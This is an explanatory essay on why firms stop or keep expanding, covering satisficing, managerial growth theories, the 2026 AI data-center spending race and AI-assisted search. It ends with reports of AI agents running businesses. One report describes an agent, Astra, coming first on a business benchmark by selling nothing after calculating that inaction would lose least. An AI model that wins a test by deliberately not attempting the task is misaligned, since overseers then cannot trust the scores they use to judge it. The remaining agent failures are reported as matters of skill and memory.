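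Satisficing may explain some of the bunching at the target, which occurred even though most of the bonus plans had no sudden jump in pay there. Bennett and colleagues offer three explanations. One is target ratcheting, which gives managers a reason not to beat a target by much. Another is fear of dismissal, since missing the target was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance that the board would force out the chief executive. That more than doubled the usual risk, although the sample contained only 31 forced departures. The third is that executives care about reaching the target for its own sake and ease off afterwards, which would be satisficing, but the researchers had no way to measure this. A company could test for it by giving managers a target that had no effect on their pay, jobs or later targets, and checking whether results still bunched just above it.

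Gopalan advises boards to use several measures, compare performance with that of competitors, and link pay to results smoothly. A smooth link removes the extra reward for earning the last dollar needed to reach the target, but it may not stop the chief executive from canceling the research project. Suppose the refrigerator company replaces her $50,000 bonus with 1 percent of each year's earnings. Canceling the project now raises this year's bonus by $3,000 and lowers the value of her shares by $2,000. If she will still be there when the project succeeds, canceling also loses her later bonuses worth $5,000, so she keeps it. If she plans to retire and sell her shares before then, she may cancel it even when earnings are far above or below the target. To change her decision, the board would have to tie part of her pay to what happens after she leaves, for example by paying her in shares that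 she can't sell until the project has had time to succeed.

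## Why firms keep expanding after meeting their targets

Managers who have met their profit target still have money and working hours to use. Suppose the refrigerator company reaches its $10 million target in October and has another $4 million in the bank that it doesn't need for current operations. Satisficing managers would stop looking for ways to raise this year's profit, but that doesn't determine what they do next. They could pay the $4 million to the owners, go home earlier, or start building a second factory.

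Managers may keep expanding after meeting their targets for several reasons. They may turn to a goal they haven't met, such as market share. They may personally gain from running a larger company. A rival may have expanded and made the company look small. Or the company may not be making full use of its engineers and machines.

### From profit to size

Cyert and March thought that managers attend to their goals one at a time. If so, meeting the profit target frees them to work on another goal. In *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, Greve (2008) tested this on general insurance companies. He assumed that managers judge their company's size against that of other insurers, and its profitability against the previous year's.

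Greve compared two predictions about a company that is smaller than its peers. Under sequential attention, its managers try to grow when profits are satisfactory and put growth aside when profits fall short. Under what Greve called activation, low profits make managers more eager to grow, because they blame the company's small size. If the refrigerator company sells 80,000 units a year and its rivals average 100,000, sequential attention predicts that it will build the factory after a good year, while activation predicts that it will build after a bad one, hoping to lower its cost per unit.

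The results supported sequential attention. Insurers below their size aspiration grew more, especially when they had met their profit goal. But an insurer needs capital to back the policies it sells, and good profits supply that capital. A small insurer that had always wanted to grow but lacked the capital would have behaved the same way.

Hutzschenreuter, Borchers and Harhoff (2020), in *Competitors matter*, observed managers' goals directly, though in a business game. Teams of students ran 156 simulated copy machine makers and stated their targets for sales and return on equity in advance. The researchers scored each team by taking its planned sales growth above market growth and subtracting its planned growth in return on equity. A high score meant that the team put growth ahead of efficiency.

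Teams put more weight on growth after their return on equity rose. The shift was weaker when competitors cut prices and somewhat stronger when they hired more salespeople. Hutzschenreuter and colleagues explain that managers see a price cut as a threat to their profits, whereas more promotion may attract new customers to the whole market. They compare this with Lufthansa, whose chief executive announced a change from growth to profit in 2019, when the airline faced price pressure in Europe.

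However, their measure may exaggerate the shift. Suppose a lucky year lifts a team's return on equity from 10 to 15 percent, and the team sensibly expects 12 percent next year. The measure would record a planned fall in efficiency, and therefore a higher priority for growth, even if the team was working just as hard on efficiency as before. The researchers also found no significant difference between how teams reacted above and below the previous year's return. The students seem to have changed their priorities gradually rather than switching at the aspiration level.

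Greve points out in *Structuring the situation* that most research on performance feedback covers only one goal, usually profit. Hu (2012) writes in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that empirical studies of how managers divide their attention had looked at two goals at most. Little is therefore known about which goal managers turn to next in a company with all five of Cyert and March's goals, or whether they would stop expanding if they met every one.

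### Spare managers and machines

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that a company nearly always has unused resources, which give it a reason to expand. Managers are the most important of these resources. For example, opening a factory takes up most of a production manager's time for two years. Once the factory runs by routine, it may need her only two days a week, and she now knows how to open another. The company already pays her for the other three days, so it can open the next factory more cheaply than a newcomer could.

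Machines create a similar incentive because companies can't buy them in every size. Suppose a metal press can handle 100,000 refrigerators a year and a paint line 150,000. A company with one of each can make 100,000 refrigerators, which leaves a third of the paint line idle. It would use both kinds of machine fully only at 300,000, with three presses and two paint lines. By then it would probably have spare capacity somewhere else, perhaps in its warehouses or its sales team.

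In Penrose's theory, a company has no natural size at which it stops growing, but there is a limit to how fast it can grow. New managers need time to learn how the company works, and experienced managers have to teach them. If the company hires too many at once, the experienced ones have little time left to plan anything new.

None of this requires satisficing. Penrose assumed that companies expand in search of profit, and using a manager's spare time is profitable if the extra income exceeds the extra cost. But managers may also expand merely to keep people busy. Spare capacity doesn't justify an expansion that will lose money, such as a $4 million factory built to use a spare paint line.

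Spare resources can also make a company complacent. *Swinging a double edged sword* (2010) tested a model based partly on Penrose's theory, using six years of data. More slack was directly associated with faster growth, but also with less entrepreneurial management, and entrepreneurial management itself raised growth. Greve's shipbuilders put their slack into research but not into production assets, which also suggests that spare resources don't always lead to a larger company.

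### Managers who prefer a larger company

Managers may want to expand even when it lowers profit, because running a larger company usually brings higher pay and more prestige. In *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), the economist William Baumol proposed that managers try to maximize sales but satisfice on profit, earning enough to satisfy the owners.

Suppose the refrigerator company can make each refrigerator for $600 and has to lower its price to sell more:

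| Refrigerators sold per year | Price | Sales revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | $900 | $54 million | $18 million |
| 80,000 | $800 | $64 million | $16 million |
| 100,000 | $700 | $70 million | $10 million |
| 120,000 | $600 | $72 million | $0 |

Managers who maximize profit would sell 60,000 units. If the owners are content with a $10 million profit, Baumol's managers would sell 100,000 units, giving up $8 million of profit for $16 million of extra revenue.

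The two kinds of manager also react differently to a new fixed cost. Suppose the city introduces a property tax of $6 million a year, regardless of output. Selling 60,000 is still the most profitable choice, so the maximizers change nothing. Baumol's managers would now earn only $4 million by selling 100,000, so they have to cut back to 80,000 to earn the required $10 million. An outsider could tell the two groups apart by their response to the tax, without knowing their intentions.

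Robin Marris, in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964), described managers who care about growth and keeping their jobs. If they expand too fast, profits suffer and the share price falls. Eventually the shares become so cheap that an outsider can buy the company, replace the managers and make money by running it better. In this account, managers stop expanding when they think further growth would risk a takeover.

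In 1986, Michael Jensen applied this reasoning to free cash flow, the cash left over after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. Paying this cash out would serve the owners, but Jensen argued that managers often spend it on poor projects and acquisitions because paying it out shrinks the resources they control. He recommended debt as a remedy, since managers can't skip interest payments as safely as they can skip dividends.

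This is hard to test because profitable companies usually have both more cash and better projects, and either could lead them to expand. To separate the two, a researcher needs companies that suddenly receive money for a reason unrelated to their prospects.

### Eleven companies that won lawsuits

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, found such companies by searching newspaper indexes for lawsuits. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost awards. They removed those whose award might have affected their current business, such as companies still making the disputed product, and kept only winners whose award was large compared with their income, which left eleven companies. Several had sued AT&T over products they no longer made.

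The awards were large, with a median of 22 percent of the company's assets, and the companies had few good uses for the money. Investors valued the median company at 52 cents per dollar of assets on its books. If new investments were worth no more per dollar than existing ones, the owners would have been better off receiving the cash.

They received little of it. The table shows the median for each use, as a share of the award after taxes and legal fees:

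| Change after the award | Median share of the award |
|---|---|
| Investment above earlier levels | 6% |
| Acquisitions of other businesses | 101% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |
| Extra share repurchases | 15% |
| Increase in long-term debt | 15% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because each median may come from a different company and because the companies also borrowed. Most stock repurchases were from large shareholders who might have challenged the managers.

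Some of the acquisitions were in industries the buyer did not know. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. Blanchard and colleagues compared each company's value three years later with what it would have been if the money spent on research, equipment and acquisitions had earned 10 percent a year. By their most straightforward measure, the median company was worth $31 million less than it would have been, although another measure showed almost no loss.

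Three companies made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that holding a lot of cash attracts buyers, so managers who want their company to stay independent have to spend it. Even managers who would rather keep the money in the bank may therefore look for something to buy.

This is good evidence that spare cash can lead managers to expand without better opportunities, but weaker evidence about satisfied companies. The median company's income was only 1 percent of its sales, and several companies were losing money. The most troubled ones bought businesses entirely outside their old lines. This could be problemistic search with money that wasn't the managers' own, since their business was failing, they needed a new one, and they could finally afford it. The awards also let several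 companies close loss-making operations, which owners would have welcomed. With only eleven companies, it is hard to separate these motives.

### The quiet life

If managers want larger companies and fear of takeover holds them back, reducing that fear should make them expand. In the late 1980s, many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when they have less reason to fear a takeover.

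A state's antitakeover law protected companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a New York factory whose parent was a Delaware corporation gained protection, while a New York factory owned by a California corporation did not. Both faced the same local economy, so comparing them removes most of the effect of local booms and recessions. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this kind of comparison using data on US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

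Protected companies built or bought fewer plants. The yearly chance that a plant was new fell by about 2 percentage points from an average of nearly 7 percent. The yearly chance that a company closed or sold a plant also fell, by about 2.5 points from an average of about 9 percent. These changes roughly canceled out, leaving no significant change in company size. Spending on equipment in existing plants didn't change noticeably either.

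Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and 4 percent for office staff, while productivity and the return on capital fell. The only sign of empire building was at head offices, where staff numbers rose by roughly 10 percent. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that these managers preferred a quiet life. Closing a plant means firing people, opening one means years of extra work, and higher wages help to avoid conflict with workers.

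This is the best evidence in the debate that companies can stop expanding when the pressure on them eases. The managers may have been satisficing. If fear of a takeover had set the lowest profit they dared to accept, the laws would have lowered that minimum, and managers would have stopped looking for improvements sooner. They may also have been maximizing their own comfort. Plant records can't distinguish the two explanations, because managers would make fewer difficult decisions in either case.

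The quiet life finding seems to contradict the lawsuit study, but managers who want to keep their jobs could have produced both results. In the lawsuit study, they had a reason to spend money because idle cash might attract a buyer for the company. The state laws made a buyer less likely, so protected managers had less reason to expand to keep their jobs, and the laws didn't give anyone extra cash. This explanation would be easy to check by comparing how protected and unprotected companies spend windfalls. If managers expand mainly to keep their companies independent, protected managers should buy fewer businesses.

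### When a rival expands

If managers use a social aspiration, meaning a target based on how other firms are doing, they may become dissatisfied with their company's size after a rival opens a new factory. Whether the companies ever stop expanding depends on how they set their targets. Two companies that each aim for the average of their sizes will converge and stop, but if each aims to be 5 percent larger than the other, both will keep expanding until they run out of money or customers.

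Rivals who maximize profit can also end up in a race. Suppose the refrigerator company and its closest competitor share a market for small freezers that is worth $8 million, and either can build a better factory for $3 million:

- If neither builds, each earns $4 million.
- If only one builds, it takes the whole market and earns $5 million after paying for the factory, while the other earns nothing.
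- If both build, they share the market again and earn $1 million each.

Building is the better choice for each company whatever its competitor does, because it yields 5 rather than 4 if the competitor doesn't build and 1 rather than 0 if it does. Both companies therefore build, although both would be better off if neither did. Neither company has an aspiration level or cares about being larger than the other.

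Rivals sometimes avoid such races. In another paper, Greve (2008) examined Norwegian general insurers that competed with one another in many markets. An insurer that attacks a rival in one market risks retaliation in other markets, so each has a reason not to pursue its rivals' customers and to grow at the same rate as they do. Greve argued that insurers abandon this restraint when they have a lot to gain from growing faster and their rivals are unlikely to notice.

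### The race to build AI data centers

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the most profitable companies in the world, and they are expanding faster than ever. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, they spent more than $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Much of it went on data centers for AI. Their plans for the whole year also grew:

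| Company | January plan for 2026 (billions of dollars) | October plan | Increase, measured between midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 | up to 30 |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 20 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 15 |

Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its spending plan from $175 billion in July to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it had built enough.

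Executives mostly justify the spending by citing demand and expected returns. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources". Google's cloud business had $462 billion in unfilled orders, and she expected capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027. Amazon's finance chief told investors in 2025 that AI offered "the potential for strong returns on invested capital over the long term", according to CFO Dive. A maximizer would give these reasons, but executives would be unlikely to tell shareholders if they were building data centers because their rivals were.

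The sales figures support them to some extent. A Chinese financial news report, 财联社's *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), reports that cloud revenue grew 82 percent at Google, 43 percent at Microsoft and 37 percent at Amazon over the year to the second quarter. A company with orders it can't fill has a good reason to build. However, some of the demand comes from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have got much of their money from investors, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If that funding stopped, some of the orders might never turn into revenue.

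Spare cash can't explain the current pace of AI spending, though it may have helped start it. By mid-2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow had dropped to $7 billion, the lowest in ten years, and Alphabet's was negative for the first time since it went public. Free cash flow is measured after capital spending, so a low figure doesn't refute Jensen, who expected managers to spend whatever they had. But 财联社 reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft also took on nearly $900 billion of new AI-related commitments in three months, including leases and power contracts that will last for years. Managers who were only using up spare cash would have stopped when it ran out.

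Shareholders could restrain spending, and their reactions to the July results differed between companies. Microsoft's shares rose by more than 15 percent and Amazon's by almost 10 percent, while Alphabet's fell by more than 6 percent and Meta's by more than 7 percent. Alphabet's investors were more worried about the spending than pleased by the growth in cloud sales, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). But special shares give the founders of Alphabet and Meta far more votes than their stakes would normally give them, so other shareholders can do little except sell.

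Expected profit explains the race better than rival-based targets do, at least for the three companies with large cloud businesses. Their spending rose with their orders, and a company with unfilled orders has a reason to build even if it has no rivals. The case is weaker for Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising and has no comparable list of waiting customers. It raised the bottom of its spending range again in October, after its shares had fallen.

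Rivalry still matters, mainly because it changes what each company expects to earn. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. In the freezer example, the worst result is likewise being the only company that didn't build. All four companies publish their spending every quarter, so none can expand unnoticed. But the possible gains are apparently too large for them to show the restraint that Greve described among insurers.

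The evidence so far can't rule out that firms base their targets on their rivals, because orders and rivals' spending have risen together. A better test will come if one company's orders weaken while the others keep building. That company should cut its plans if it maximizes expected profit, unless it has reason to think the orders will return, but it would go on building if it wants to keep up with its rivals.

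### When companies stop and when they go on

The conditions below come from theories and studies of very different quality, so the last column gives the basis for each:

| What matters | Companies tend to stop when | Companies tend to go on when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other goals | they have met their goals for size as well as profit | profit is satisfactory but they are smaller than their peers | insurers and a business game; little evidence on more than two goals |
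| Managers' time | managers are fully occupied or still training newcomers | finished projects leave experienced managers free | Penrose's theory; mixed evidence on slack |
| Required profit | further growth would push profit below what owners accept | profit is well above that minimum and managers prefer size | Baumol's theory |
| Spare cash | lenders or owners can claim it | managers control it and can buy other businesses | eleven companies that won lawsuits |
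| Threat of takeover | the law protects managers, who then open and close fewer plants | managers fear that idle cash will attract a buyer | thousands of US plants for protection; three mergers for idle cash |
| Rivals | each expects retaliation if it expands | a company that stands still would lose its customers | insurers for restraint; a simple model and the AI race for expansion |
| Expected return | the next project would earn less than its cost of capital and managers serve the owners | unfilled orders or new opportunities promise more than the cost of capital | standard theory; cloud companies' orders in 2026 |

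## What changes when managers use AI

AI can make it much cheaper for managers to look for improvements. In the compressor example, the refrigerator company paid $2,000 to test each supplier's product, and every saving from zero to $100,000 was equally likely. Suppose an AI system can work out the saving just as accurately from engineering data for $200. How much the company gains depends on whether its managers raise the minimum saving they will accept.

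### Cheaper search and old targets

With money in thousands of dollars, the best threshold z (the reservation value) solves (100 − z)²/200 = 0.2 and rises from 80 to about 93.7. About one supplier in sixteen offers more than that, so the company now tests about 16 on average instead of 5. Its total spending on tests still falls, from 10 to about 3.2, because each test costs a tenth as much and the company runs only about three times as many.

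| The company accepts anything above | Net result when a test costs 2 | Net result when a test costs 0.2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 79.5 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 89 | 9 |
| 95 | 57.5 | 93.5 | 36 |
| the best threshold at each cost (80, then 93.7) | 80 | 93.7 | 13.7 |

Managers who keep an aspiration level of 60 gain only what they save on testing fees. They choose the same suppliers as before, and they are now 14.2 short of the best possible result, up from 5. Managers who had always insisted on 95 gain the most, because their standard was far too high when tests were expensive but is now nearly right.

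These gains occur only if the total cost of evaluating each option falls. If AI finds the names of a hundred more suppliers but the company still has to pay $2,000 to test each compressor, the best threshold stays at 80.

Managers could reach the new threshold without calculating it if they adjust their aspirations to their results. Suppose they start with a threshold of 60 and then set each new one at the average saving the previous search would yield, minus testing fees. Their threshold would go from 60 to 79.5, 88.8, 92.6 and then 93.6, which is almost exactly right. But if they ignore the fees, it would go to 80, 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75, and keep climbing. At 98.75 they would test 80 suppliers on average and net only about 83. Real managers would also see single results instead of averages, so one lucky find could push their threshold too high.

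### Pricing software and managers who override it

Some software removes the manager's aspiration level from the decision. A pricing algorithm can try a price, observe sales, and keep adjusting the price to raise profit, without stopping at a satisfactory level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that, according to developers, a large majority of businesses using such software let it run without human intervention.

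In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German fuel stations, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. If managers had been satisficing and leaving money unearned, the software should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor nearby.

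The researchers had no list of adopters, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how it reacted to rivals, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four habits changed within four weeks, which happened at about 20 percent of stations. Because adopters might have had better managers, the researchers predicted adoption from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology regardless of who manages them. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. In small markets where every station adopted, margins were almost 40 percent higher than in those where none did.

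The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition. Once every station in a market had adopted it, stations were more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, so undercutting won few customers. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station had adopted, perhaps because the algorithms needed time to learn this response.

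The lack of a clear gain in monopolists' margins, the profit on each liter, is evidence against the idea that station managers had been settling for prices that were too low. It doesn't show that their prices were right, because a station that had been charging too much could earn more in total by accepting a smaller margin. The 2021 version found that the highest prices fell at monopoly stations that adopted the software, but a researcher would need to know how much fuel those stations sold to tell whether their total profit rose.

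In many companies, managers can override the decisions of AI. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products, but managers monitor the prices and can change them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that when merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool, their overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 percent.

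But they raised it for products whose sales were still growing, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has little sales history to use for a newer product, while the merchant may have heard about it from suppliers or customers. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests having buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm decide how much goes to each store.

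Satisficing doesn't explain the harmful overrides well. Accepting a good-enough recommendation takes less effort than replacing it, so we would expect satisficing merchants to accept it. The merchants who overrode the tool probably overestimated how much they knew about the older products. Aspiration levels may still affect when managers override the tool, and the retailer could check whether merchants do so more often after missing a sales target.

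### Advice that managers still have to judge

In a minute, a chatbot can suggest twenty ways to raise profit, but the owner still has to work out which of them would help. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested such advice in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included farms, restaurants and internet cafés. According to Columbia Business School, half of them got an AI assistant on WhatsApp, powered by GPT-4, while the others got ordinary training guides. The researchers then asked about revenue and profit for roughly two and a half months.

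The AI assistant had no detectable effect on average. Businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The estimate for the businesses that had been doing well is less certain, but the difference between the two groups was statistically clear.

Both groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. The weaker entrepreneurs more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more. Suppose a shop buys a shirt for 800 shillings and sells it for 1,000. A 10 percent price cut halves its profit on each shirt, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. Entrepreneurs could get plausible ideas from the assistant with almost no effort, but finding out whether those ideas would work was still nearly as hard as before.

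Taking the first plausible remedy looks like satisficing. Cyert and March would expect owners in trouble to do this, but also to search more. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, however, the weaker entrepreneurs asked about as many questions as the stronger ones, and the same kinds of questions. This is only weak evidence against problemistic search, because the trial compared businesses by their past performance, and a business that does worse than others may still meet its owner's aims.

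A trial with 515 fast-growing startups addresses more directly what makes managers search further. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026) told some of the firms how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. These firms looked for uses of AI in a wider range of their activities and found 44 percent more uses than the other firms did.

Since only the information differed, the other firms must have stopped looking while there were still uses to find. The examples may have raised the founders' social aspirations by showing them they were behind their peers. They may also have persuaded founders that further search would be worthwhile, in which case a maximizer would have reacted the same way. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some founders only how many uses their peers had found, and others only how to find them.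 The first group could still infer something about their prospects from the numbers, but would get no practical help.

Surveys show how far AI use has spread inside companies more clearly than why managers stop there. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms (66 percent) use AI to help with existing tasks and that only 2 percent report employment reductions. Firms that use AI in more parts of the business also tend to perform better. AI may have improved their results, or good results may have given them spare money to experiment, which Cyert and March call slack search. If firms adopted AI mainly because of poor results, we would expect those using it more widely to perform worse, at least until the AI improved their results.

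### Satisficing rules written into software

People can build their own stopping rules into software that searches on their behalf. In *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2012) gave people the problem of buying a television. Prices follow a bell curve with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and each store visit costs 15. Shoppers can return to any store they have visited. The best policy is to buy as soon as they find a price of 789 or lower, however many stores are left.

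Five judges classified the strategies that 53 people described. On average, they judged that about 28 people looked for a certain price but gave up after a set number of stores and bought the cheapest television found so far. About 8 used only a price and 12 used only a number of stores. Nobody named the best threshold, though several came close with rules such as buying below 800.

That rule would cost on average less than 1 more than the best policy. The best fixed number of stores to visit is seven, but always visiting seven and then buying from the cheapest would cost about 835 instead of 789. Having a threshold therefore did less harm than ignoring prices when deciding whether to keep searching.

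Computer science students then wrote 41 programs to do the shopping. Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 14 of them to get the best possible result and the other 27 to copy their own way of shopping. The students had two weeks to write their programs and a third week to improve them after learning how they compared with the rest of the class. Part of their course grade depended on the result. The two groups did about equally well. Their programs paid about 830 on average, including the cost of visits, compared with about 790 for the best policy.

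Rosenfeld and Kraus think people had trouble turning a verbal description into a mathematical problem and then solving it. Computing power wasn't the obstacle, since any computer can find the 789 threshold almost instantly.

They found the same with a harder task, in which a monopolist sets a product's price and quality for 50 periods. The profit formula had only two unknowns. A program could work them out from the first two periods, then look up the best decisions in a table prepared beforehand. Most of the 57 programs that students wrote fell well short of the best result. When 20 other people described their strategies in words, the judges found that about 15 dealt with price and quality one at a time, usually starting with price. Cyert and March had described managers handling conflicting goals in much the same way.

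A current AI model can solve the television problem for anyone who describes it. But a manager who asks only for a list of stores selling below 900 will get the list and keep a poor threshold, which costs about 820 on average. Some developers now build aspiration levels into AI systems. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that raises or lowers its standards for conflicting goals, such as security and speed, and rejects every option if none meets its minimum standards.

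### Heavy use at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers can search for alternatives with unusually little effort because AI agents can write their code and monitor their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they use these agents and what they produce. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at about three-quarters of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. The heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day.

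In the compressor example, total spending on search fell when each test became cheaper, whereas OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI enormously. The researchers could still be maximizing, because the fall in spending depends on the assumption that no saving can exceed $100,000. If savings followed an exponential distribution, in which very large ones are rare but have no upper limit, a maximizer would respond to a tenfold fall in the cost of a test by running ten times as many tests and spending the same amount. If very large savings were more common than that, total spending would rise. Research may be like this, since one excellent idea can be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

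Researchers may also be using agents for work they used to do themselves, without searching further. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in a LessWrong comment, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that OpenAI's charts show AI use rising about 900 percent since July, while experiments per researcher have almost leveled off. If each experiment tests a new idea, researchers are testing only slightly more ideas than before.

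This could mean that they are satisfied with the number of experiments they already run. But an experiment also needs time on expensive computers, and agents don't make that time cheaper. When experiments per researcher reached a record in August, the supply of computing power had also grown substantially, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. If computing time is the main cost of an experiment, agents may have reduced the total cost very little, and a maximizer would have little reason to run more. The agents may also have helped researchers choose better experiments, which a count of experiments wouldn't show.

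Token use, lines of code and numbers of experiments measure activity, so we can't tell from them what result a researcher considers good enough or whether that standard has risen. To find out, OpenAI could ask researchers at the start of a project what improvement would be enough for them to stop, then compare the answers of researchers with more and less access to agents. It would have to assign access at random, because the most ambitious researchers may also use agents most.

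## How AI agents behave when they run a business

Several companies now let AI agents run small businesses, and researchers have built simulated companies in which many agents can face the same market. In both, agents often stop looking for ways to earn more. An agent may stop because it has reached a result it treats as good enough, which would be satisficing. But it may also stop because it lacks the skill to find anything better, is trying to avoid bankruptcy, or has too little time left for further investment to pay off.

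### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. Under its instructions, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The AI agent Claudius lost money running a shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. It raised a price because of high demand only once.

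The shop was making no profit, so satisfaction with current profits is an unlikely reason for Claude to pass up an easy $85 on the soft drink. Cyert and March would expect losses to make a manager search harder. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, which could explain the discounts. It doesn't explain the missed soft drink sale, since ordering the drink would also have pleased the customer. Poor business skill is a simpler explanation.

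Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius better tools and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $408.75 for the day, or 208 percent of target, then urged Claudius towards a quarterly target of $15,000, of which the shop had earned 18 percent. A satisficer with only the daily target would have stopped, but one with an unmet quarterly target would have continued, as a maximizer would.

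Cash had targets but still approved most of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It refused more than a hundred and approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas discounts gave up only part of it.

The shop stopped losing money in most weeks, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The rule didn't raise any target, so its success suggests that the earlier losses came from poor skill rather than low standards. However, Anthropic made several changes during the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.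 The business also expanded to New York and London, but Anthropic started the expansion because employees there felt left out.

### Andon Labs' shop, café and online businesses

Andon Labs, the AI safety startup that helped run the office shop, has since opened larger businesses. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a leased store in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. By August 2026 the store had made sales but no profit. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a September local news report, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

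The AI agent Luna had written an attendance policy for its staff, but lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Forgetting can look like satisficing, because an agent can't compare results with a standard it no longer remembers. An outsider might have thought Luna considered the worker's attendance good enough.

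Poor memory can also make an agent buy too much. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000 and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within a month the café had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of goods. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On other days it ordered bread too late. A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an order had dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

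The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. An owner interested only in profit might close it, but Andon Labs runs its businesses as experiments, so the café staying open doesn't show that Mona would choose to continue.

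Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 lost money. One, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. Another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503.

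新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra came first without selling anything. Its businesses lost $89 on average, compared with $203 for Claude's, which made 11 of the 12 sales. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs reportedly attributed more to pessimism than to data.

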